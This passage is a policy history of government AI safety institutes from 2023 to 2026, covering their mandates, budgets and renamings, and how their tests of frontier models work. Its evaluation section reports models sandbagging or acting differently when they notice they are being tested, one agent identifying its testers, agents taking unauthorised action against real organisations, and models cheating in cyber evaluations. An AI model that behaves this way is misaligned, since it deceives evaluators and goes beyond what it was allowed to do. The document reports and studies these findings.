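| Main purpose | National capability and wide adoption of safe, reliable models | Safety research, with economic opportunities alongside | Evaluating risks from the most capable systems |
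| Leadership | No chair yet; Matt Clifford, head of a research agency, advising | Ian Hogarth | Hogarth, with a board mostly from AI research and national security |
| Early work | Pilots in public services | Research before the summit and advice on international standards | Tests for dangers such as help with cyber or biological attacks |

Between April and September 2023, the government broadened what it meant by a "safe" model. At first it meant one that a hospital could rely on, but by September the government also wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack the hospital. Hogarth gave the Lords the example of WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts in 2017 and caused about £90 million of damage. WannaCry did not depend on AI, but Hogarth used it to show that failures of national security also affect patients.

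The new purpose needed different staff. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science and technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had interrupted his doctorate to join. By 12 September the taskforce had ten, and Hogarth said that recruitment had been its main expense so far and that some candidates could earn ten times as much in industry. In the second progress report, at the end of October, Hogarth (2023) wrote that research capacity had since tripled and that the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. These included ARC's testing team, which had tested GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

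Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor on the board, and promised more appointments. He called the choice of priorities "a sequencing challenge" and said the taskforce would deal with national security first, because delay there could do serious harm, while developing other work in parallel. His defence is reasonable as long as the other work follows.

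Lawrence supported the taskforce but asked why the defence ministry was not doing the security work. He also warned that a central group of experts can gain technical knowledge quickly but struggles to pass it on to the rest of an organisation. Brooks wanted more support for small and open models, as in France, where he said the government had directed €40 million to open-source development.

The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, still listed the original aims of strengthening British AI capability and finding public-sector uses for AI among the taskforce's jobs. The government had therefore reordered its priorities without formally abandoning any. The money it redirected had been meant for building and using AI, so in this case research on extreme risks did not displace research on present harms, though it may still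 have drawn ministers' attention away from those harms.

### Why Britain changed its mind

Sunak's stated reason, in his June speech, was that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all". The timing supports this, since Hinton's departure, the meeting with the company heads and the extinction statement all fell in the seven weeks between the April announcement and the speech. The pause letter came before the April announcement and had little visible effect on it. Hassabis also privately briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

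Sunak had other motives too. He told the technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and being early gave a medium-sized country a chance to lead. The budget was also better suited to safety research than to the original plan. Brooks put the cost of developing GPT-4 at about $100 million, so Britain's £100 million, then worth about $125 million, might have paid for one model that was out of date by the time it was finished. The same money could make Britain the leading public funder of a neglected subject. Ministers did not give this as a reason, but they would have had to consider the costs if they had tried to compete with OpenAI.

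Research, such as testing models, also allowed the government to respond without new laws. Ministers could therefore keep the light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that Hayward noted at the time.

Some journalists credited or blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and had taken up AI risk early. Its supporters had spent years developing ideas and training specialists, which helps to explain why both were available when a government needed them quickly. It does not explain why ministers became interested in May 2023 rather than earlier.

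### A US research programme that began before ChatGPT

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a safety research programme in February 2023, two months before the British funding. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in grants of up to $1.5 million. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the call followed a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun well before ChatGPT appeared.

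NSF's partners in the programme were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropic organisations. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. A public agency was now choosing which projects received some of the private money for research on these risks. NSF barred employees of either organisation from taking part in proposals.

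Applicants had to define exactly what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and provide mathematical or experimental evidence. NSF was interested in methods for recognising unfamiliar situations, monitoring systems in use and inspecting a model's internal logic. It wanted to prevent both obvious errors and silent failures, including "competently achieving unintended objectives". Russell had described this problem of a machine that works well towards the wrong goal.

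The programme excluded research that improved safety only by making a system more accurate. It also excluded work on protecting systems from adversaries, so a project on how users bypass a chatbot's refusals would probably not have qualified.

NSF later listed 11 projects that shared $10.9 million, in an announcement Cooper (2024) dates to June 2024. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for controlling machines. A Harvard project on generative AI mentioned ChatGPT, and researchers in California and Illinois planned to test and enforce safety limits on AI systems that generate sequences. The emphasis on physical systems makes sense because the programme demanded guarantees, which are hard even to define for a chatbot.

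### The executive order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went much further towards testing frontier systems. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No company was known to have used that much computation to train a model at the time, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

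For research, Biden instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. NSF had to start a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, data and models, and found at least four more AI research institutes. He also called for training 500 new researchers by 2025.

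The order combined the older aims of talent and scientific leadership with the new interest in dangerous capabilities. It provided no new money, because only Congress can do that, so agencies had to use their existing budgets or ask for more.

A president can also easily withdraw a predecessor's order. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Projects begun under the order did not automatically end, and the research resource pilot, which NSF had started in January 2024, continued.

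### What researchers had shown and what they expected

By October 2023, generative AI had caused documented harm. A New York judge had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A software fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details, and Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked the service over privacy concerns. In July, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety also showed that safeguards were weak by demonstrating an automated way of making several leading chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse.

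For the gravest risks, the evidence was much weaker. No one had shown that a language model had helped anybody carry out a biological attack, and in the only well-known test of self-copying, the model had failed. The concern rested on forecasts. In July, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that models might be able to supply the missing steps for a biological attack within two or three years. Hogarth told the Lords that the computing power developers gave a model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow another million-fold in the next. Past growth was good evidence that models would become more capable, but weaker evidence about which dangerous abilities they would gain, and no evidence about whether safeguards would keep up.

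British officials were fairly open about this uncertainty. GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The government's definition of frontier AI included models that would "match or exceed" the best available, so its assessment had to cover systems that did not yet exist. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) carried a notice that it did not represent official policy. Its reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. On 26 October, officials acknowledged in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that experts held a range of views.

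Sunak's speech that day was more dramatic. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that he raised the possibility of extinction and of humanity losing control of AI completely. Sunak also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that it was too early to write laws for technology the government did not yet understand.

That position contains a sound argument for research. If a forecast of disaster is uncertain, banning a useful technology may be an expensive mistake, while testing the forecast costs little by comparison and improves later decisions. But this is not a reason to put extreme risks first. *WIRED*'s *Britain’s Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess* (2023) reported that many British AI experts wanted Sunak to concentrate on nearer problems, and testing whether a model can help make bioweapons does nothing for someone wrongly refused a loan by an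 automated system. Sunak nevertheless used the speech to announce that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

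## November 2023 to 2025: safety institutes are founded, funded and renamed

### Bletchley and the first two institutes

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks, both from deliberate misuse and from systems that people cannot control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

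The summit produced two practical projects, although its declaration did not commit anyone to a law or a budget. Governments backed the international review that Bengio would chair, and a group of leaders and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models. Sunak launched the UK institute on the second day, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as Britain's contribution to that testing.

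Ministers set out its mandate in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and Donelan's foreword compared the release of ChatGPT to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its early tests would probably cover four areas:

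- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- weaknesses in a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

Ministers used a broad definition of AI safety, which included psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones.

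The institute was not a regulator. It relied on companies to give it access voluntarily and had no say in whether they released a model. Ministers said that it would not declare any system safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the taskforce's two other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability, so the institute could concentrate on safety.

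The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed that much. By early 2024, Hogarth reported that the team had 23 technical researchers, and he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team had also begun testing models before their release.

Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced an American safety institute during the same summit. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no regulatory role in AI. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the institute's job was to support the tasks that Biden's executive order had given the Commerce Department. The American National Standards Institute reported in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) that the institute's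 remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the US institute's limited resources at $10 million and about a dozen staff. The institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing.

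### Seoul and the institutes that followed

Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio's team presented an interim version of its review, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of safety institutes, although several did not have one yet.

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues compared the seven bodies that existed or were being set up:

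| Body | Main functions | Regulatory powers | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | None | £100 million until 2030 |
| US institute | Evaluations, standards | None | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan's institute | Evaluation methods, standards | None | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | Enforces the EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set up |
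| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Research | None | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Canadian institute (planned) | Evaluations | None | C$50 million |
| France's evaluation centre | Research, innovation, evaluations | None | Unclear |

These budgets are hard to compare. The British figure is the taskforce's original sum and leaves out the yearly funding ministers had promised. The EU figure covers the start of an office that regulates AI across the single market. Singapore founded its centre months before the release of ChatGPT and named it the country's safety institute only in May 2024, so the centre's funding was not prompted by generative AI.

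The institutes all worked on testing, but Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK institute had published significant work on specific evaluations. Japan's government, which founded its institute in February 2024, said the institute would do no research and development of its own. Its staff would survey the field, examine other institutes' test methods and help write guidelines for business. They also aimed to strengthen the local business environment, and they worked out how Japan's guidelines corresponded to NIST's, which helps companies that have to follow both.

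Several other governments built their institutes from existing organisations. South Korea opened one inside a state-funded electronics laboratory in November 2024. In January 2025 France linked four public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national computer science institute, under the name INESIA, without creating a new legal entity. India announced an institute the same month, to be made up largely of existing universities and laboratories. Australia announced one in November 2025.

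Only the EU office could compel a company to do anything. Araujo and colleagues thought most institutes were better off without such powers, because a small technical body can hire quickly, stay out of political fights and keep companies willing to cooperate. They also gave the opposing argument that rules may be sounder if the people who write and enforce them understand the technology.

An institute without legal powers is vulnerable because it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that some leading companies had not given the UK institute the early access they had promised, but the institute denied this. By June at least one company, Anthropic, had let the UK institute test a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release, and the institute shared the results with its American counterpart. Companies had some incentive to cooperate, because governments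 could pass stricter laws if they refused.

The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members wanted to make their testing methods compatible, so that developers wouldn't have to deal with a different approach from each institute and results would be easier to compare. Companies, however, worried that governments would share sensitive details of their models with each other. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that only high-income countries had set up institutes so far, which left out most developing countries. China attended the summits but preferred to work through the United Nations.

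In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their shared work fairly accurately and leaves out the word "safety", which the British and American members had already removed from their own names.

### Canada adds a safety programme

On 7 April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion for computing power, C$350 million for AI adoption and C$50 million for AI safety. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) linked the safety money to the Bletchley Declaration, which Canada had signed. Safety received about 2% of the package, close to the share technical standards received in the 2021 budget.

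The institute itself followed on 12 November. In *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, CIFAR's Justine Brooks (2024) described two research streams, led overall by ISED, the industry department. CIFAR received C$27 million for one stream, in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's main laboratory organisation, would run the other, on subjects the government chose, such as cybersecurity and national security.

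The arrangement kept the academic freedom of the 2017 research chairs but restricted it to one broad subject. Unlike the chairs, it also gave the government a way to get answers to its own questions. CIFAR's money probably came out of the C$50 million, which would have left C$23 million for the government-directed work and the institute's other costs.

CIFAR took a broad view of safety that included privacy, the safe use of AI in health care and the evaluation of advanced models. The starting point for choosing priorities, however, was the international review led by Bengio, which concentrated on general-purpose systems. The first grants were small. In June 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (Karadeglija, 2025) reported ten projects at $100,000 each, together less than 4% of CIFAR's allocation.

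Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said in a March 2025 interview with Brooks that the field had come a long way since 2018, "especially with the advent of generative AI". She said that as systems became more advanced, people were starting to understand that the most powerful ones carried significant risks, so AI safety had become a new area of focus. CIFAR would continue to support basic and applied research on other topics.

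Strome's account is the clearest statement from inside the Canadian programme that more capable systems changed its priorities. The timing supports her account, since neither of the strategy's first two phases had a safety research programme. But she was explaining the decision afterwards, on behalf of an organisation that had received money because of it, and ministers had emphasised public trust when they announced it. She also said that other countries were working on safety only within government, but the UK institute gave grants to outside researchers.

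### Three reasons, and what governments paid for

Governments founded these institutes mainly to reduce serious harm, to build enough trust for people to adopt AI, and to give the state its own expertise. Ministers often gave all three reasons in the same document, so their spending is a better guide to which mattered most.

Britain's spending fits the aim of reducing harm fairly well, because most of the tests it planned concerned dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The US institute had the same aim but few resources, with a dozen people to cover everything from national security to individual rights.

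Testing also reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. If the UK institute found that an unreleased model gave novices real help in growing a dangerous virus, its staff could warn the developer and ministers. The developer might then strengthen the safeguards, but the institute could not delay the release. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued in 2024 that developers can game tests, and that a model examined on its own may cause different harms once a hospital or a school uses it.

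The UK government had accepted from the start that testing alone was not enough, and had also promised research on safer systems. The AI Security Institute later reported more than £15 million in grant funding, which is substantial for academic research but far less than the institute's own budget.

**Building trust.** Britain's founding paper predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". Raimondo argued in a U.S. Department of Commerce release in May 2024 that "safety fosters innovation". Canada relied on this reason most heavily. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, said the new institute would play a key role in building public trust. CIFAR (2024) cited unnamed recent studies to claim that many Canadian businesses were not using AI because they lacked confidence in its safety.

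Canada's budget suggests that its government did not see mistrust as the main obstacle to AI adoption. It allocated seven times as much to promoting adoption directly as to safety, and 40 times as much to computing power. A business may also decide against using AI because it costs too much or because nobody on its staff knows how to use it, and a safety institute can't do much about either problem.

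Testing frontier systems is a particularly indirect way to win customers' confidence. A company that wants software to process invoices needs to know how often the software gets a figure wrong, and a test of the underlying model's knowledge of nerve agents does not measure that. The Canadian projects on health care and privacy are closer to what ordinary users worry about. The argument that testing builds trust is stronger if trust depends on avoiding a disaster, because one serious attack carried out with AI could turn the public against the technology for years. In that case, trust is mostly a further benefit of reducing harm.

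The British government argued that developers ran most of the tests on the most advanced systems, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also claimed that only governments could test for threats to national security, because the work required very sensitive knowledge.

Spending supports this reason best. Hogarth had called recruitment the taskforce's main expense in its first months, and its researchers became the core of the institute. The US institute also spent its small budget on a specialist team. Canada did this less, giving over half its safety money to CIFAR, although the National Research Council would gain some expertise from the other stream. Japan wanted enough knowledge to use other countries' tests, which is much cheaper than developing its own.

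Expertise was also the easiest aim to achieve, because a government can hire 50 researchers within a year but may never know whether it prevented an attack.

### Paris puts adoption first

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. Four months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had written that France's preference for innovation over safety might be "a concerning detour". They had also recognised its appeal to countries without a frontier developer, which had more to gain from AI in health, education and farming than from testing American models. India's experts were already discussing AI in those terms.

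President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, most of it private. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It gave little space to the risks of frontier systems, although Bengio's team had published the first full edition of its review less than two weeks before the summit.

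The United States and Britain refused to sign. British officials said the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. Their objection was consistent with the change the government announced three days after the summit ended.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

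Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. Their statements conflict with the founding mandate, which included tests for biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. They fit the institute's actual work more accurately, because the evaluations it described in May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and weak safeguards, but not bias. The renaming therefore removed a commitment that had received little attention.

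One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He welcomed action on crime but warned that the institute might no longer examine a range of harms to people and society that it had once promised to address. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw the partnership as a turn towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and argued that these uses could themselves endanger national security because the models have security flaws that an enemy could exploit.

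Kyle (2025) replied to the first objection in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are reliable and fair. How well this division works depends on the other programmes' resources. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had offered companies up to £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023. The assurance work added to those resources, but neither programme had a research team like the institute's.

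Kyle's letter is clearer about loss of control. In it, he cited the warning by Bengio's team that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said that Britain could not safely ignore this. Soon afterwards, the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers that covered the subject. Hogarth listed "human oversight over autonomous systems" among the fund's purposes in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The institute also continued some research on society, and in 2025 it published work on political persuasion and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

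Trust remained one of the government's reasons for addressing AI's risks. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle promised economic growth and smaller government from AI, then said that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* linked the £5 million fund to public confidence and wider adoption.

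The institute gained no new powers over companies. In July 2025, an MP asked whether it would receive statutory powers. Clark (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This left open who would oversee a general-purpose model before it was put to a particular use.

### The US institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation

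The American institute's position had been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order it had been created to support. In March *WIRED* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. In the new version, NIST asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" instead.

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard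 Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

The US centre's tasks changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, help write guidelines and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude loss of control, because the evidence for it was mostly indirect in mid-2025, whereas laboratory tests can show whether a model finds software flaws. The phrase "such as" gives the staff some room to include it.

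Tasks connected with competition between countries replaced individual rights on the list. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. As an institute, it had helped to found an international safety network, and it now had instructions to oppose some of the rules that its partners might write.

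Conservative groups had argued that a focus on safety would slow American companies in their competition with China, and the new mandate largely addressed that objection. Supporters of testing were still relieved. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, and credited support from both parties.

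### What ended, what continued and what it cost

The mandates from before and after the two announcements compare as follows:

| Area of work | UK institute from February 2025 | US centre from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Continued as a priority | Continued as a priority |
| Loss of control | Continued | Not named |
| Bias, discrimination and individual rights | Left to other programmes | Removed |
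| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not named |
| Models from other countries | Tests of models "wherever they come from" | New emphasis on adversaries' systems |
| Other governments' regulations | No role | New task of opposing those it considers burdensome |

Neither government cut its institute's budget much when it renamed it. In Britain, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. DSIT, the science department, allocated £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Its plans show £66 million for what appears to be the year before, so the institute faced a 9% cut and then three years of inflation reducing the value of its budget. Even so, Britain had kept its promise to fund the institute until the end of the decade. The same action plan included up to £500 million for a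 Sovereign AI Unit to develop British AI capability.

The US centre's budget stayed small. The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes an allocation of "up to" $10 million for the centre, the same amount that Araujo and colleagues had reported for the original institute. That wording guaranteed the centre no minimum, whereas NIST's AI research as a whole was guaranteed at least $55 million. The centre's maximum was about 0.5% of NIST's total funding, which members of Congress put at $1.85 billion in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

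At 2025 exchange rates, the UK institute's budget was almost nine times that of the US institute, even though most of the leading developers were in the United States. However, other US agencies, such as the Department of Energy, also had staff who could test models for dangerous abilities.

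## 2024 to 2026: what tests of frontier systems found

Testing continued after both renamings, and much of the detailed public evidence comes from Britain. The UK institute (AISI) published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, and AISI published further results throughout 2026.

### How a capability evaluation works

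Evaluators start with a possible harm, such as an AI agent taking over a company's computer network. They can't test this on a real company, so they build a task that stands in for the attack. The UK institute built a cyber range, or practice network, called The Last Ones. It simulates a corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the system to controlling all of it.

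Other tasks are smaller. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. In biology, the institute asks models open-ended questions, or has them write instructions for an experiment, which it marks against a list of criteria.

The evaluators then decide how much help to give the model. They provide instructions, software tools and a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. They also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. These choices can change the score a lot. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Their best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used.

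Evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do, so the AI Security Institute ran its cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. Under these conditions, some agents took unauthorised action against real organisations in 2026.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. People with PhDs averaged 38% on the institute's biology questions, so a model that scores 50% has done well. For cyber tasks, the comparison is usually the time a human expert would need, so a "one-hour task" would take an expert an hour.

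The least certain step is inferring from a test how a model would perform in the real world. A model may fail only because it ran out of tokens, or succeed only because nobody was defending the network. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and some models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases a model recognised that it was being tested and acted differently. The search could only find intentions that a model had written out in its reasoning.

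Hiding a test from the system being tested may also be getting harder. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent confined to one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, averaged 16. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

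A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, the institute's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is an attack on industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

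Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that chance:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%.

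The ranges overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in total), so these runs don't establish that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 28%. The April version of Mythos Preview's three completions are therefore too few to separate it clearly from Opus 4.6, and the average number of steps is more informative because it counts partial progress. The newer version's six completions are enough to separate it from Opus 4.6, because its whole range lies above 28%.

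A single completion shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, which matters because an attacker may be able to try again. If the true success rate were 30%, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. The test range doesn't check this assumption, because it has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain.

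AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said it will add them.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

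The institute measures change over time with a larger set of shorter tasks. Its staff estimate how long each task would take an expert, record how often a model succeeds, and work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which they call the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. This may be partly because the later estimate starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, while the trend in the December report goes back to early 2023.

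Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, and its test could do little to settle the question. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could show only a minimum for its ability.

The human times are also uncertain, because experts attempted just over a third of the tasks and the times for the rest are estimates. Still, the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4. METR measures software tasks more generally, so the similar figure is independent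 evidence of rapid growth.

The institute limits all its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, while The Last Ones allows 100 million. Without the low limit, recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon, but with it, the results understate what the models can do. The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, and they saw no plateau.

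The same problem affects tests in other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budget on tests of mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge, and added the institute's cyber results. Larger budgets helped substantially in several fields, but not equally in all of them. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a fixed, low budget can therefore understate progress between generations of models.

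McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores against computing budgets instead of a single score. This would be useful to a security ministry because the low end of the curve shows what an amateur could achieve and the high end shows what a foreign state might. In their cyber tests, the software signalled whether a model had succeeded, so it could keep trying after a failure. This could make the scores look generous, although real intruders also generally find out whether they have got in.

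Test results can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to measure. Cheating is especially hard to interpret in cyber tests, because hackers also find unintended ways into systems.

Together, these results are strong evidence that models became much better at attacking undefended systems between 2024 and 2026. The exact rate of improvement is much less certain, and so is how well models would do against an alert security team.

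### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models came to score well above specialists on written tests. They first beat people with PhDs on the institute's biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best score was roughly 61%, compared with 38% for the experts. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the most advanced systems a little over 80%.

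The institute also tested whether models help non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. It scored the instructions on a ten-point scale for whether they contained every essential component. AISI staff had checked the scale by trying out selected instructions in a laboratory. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

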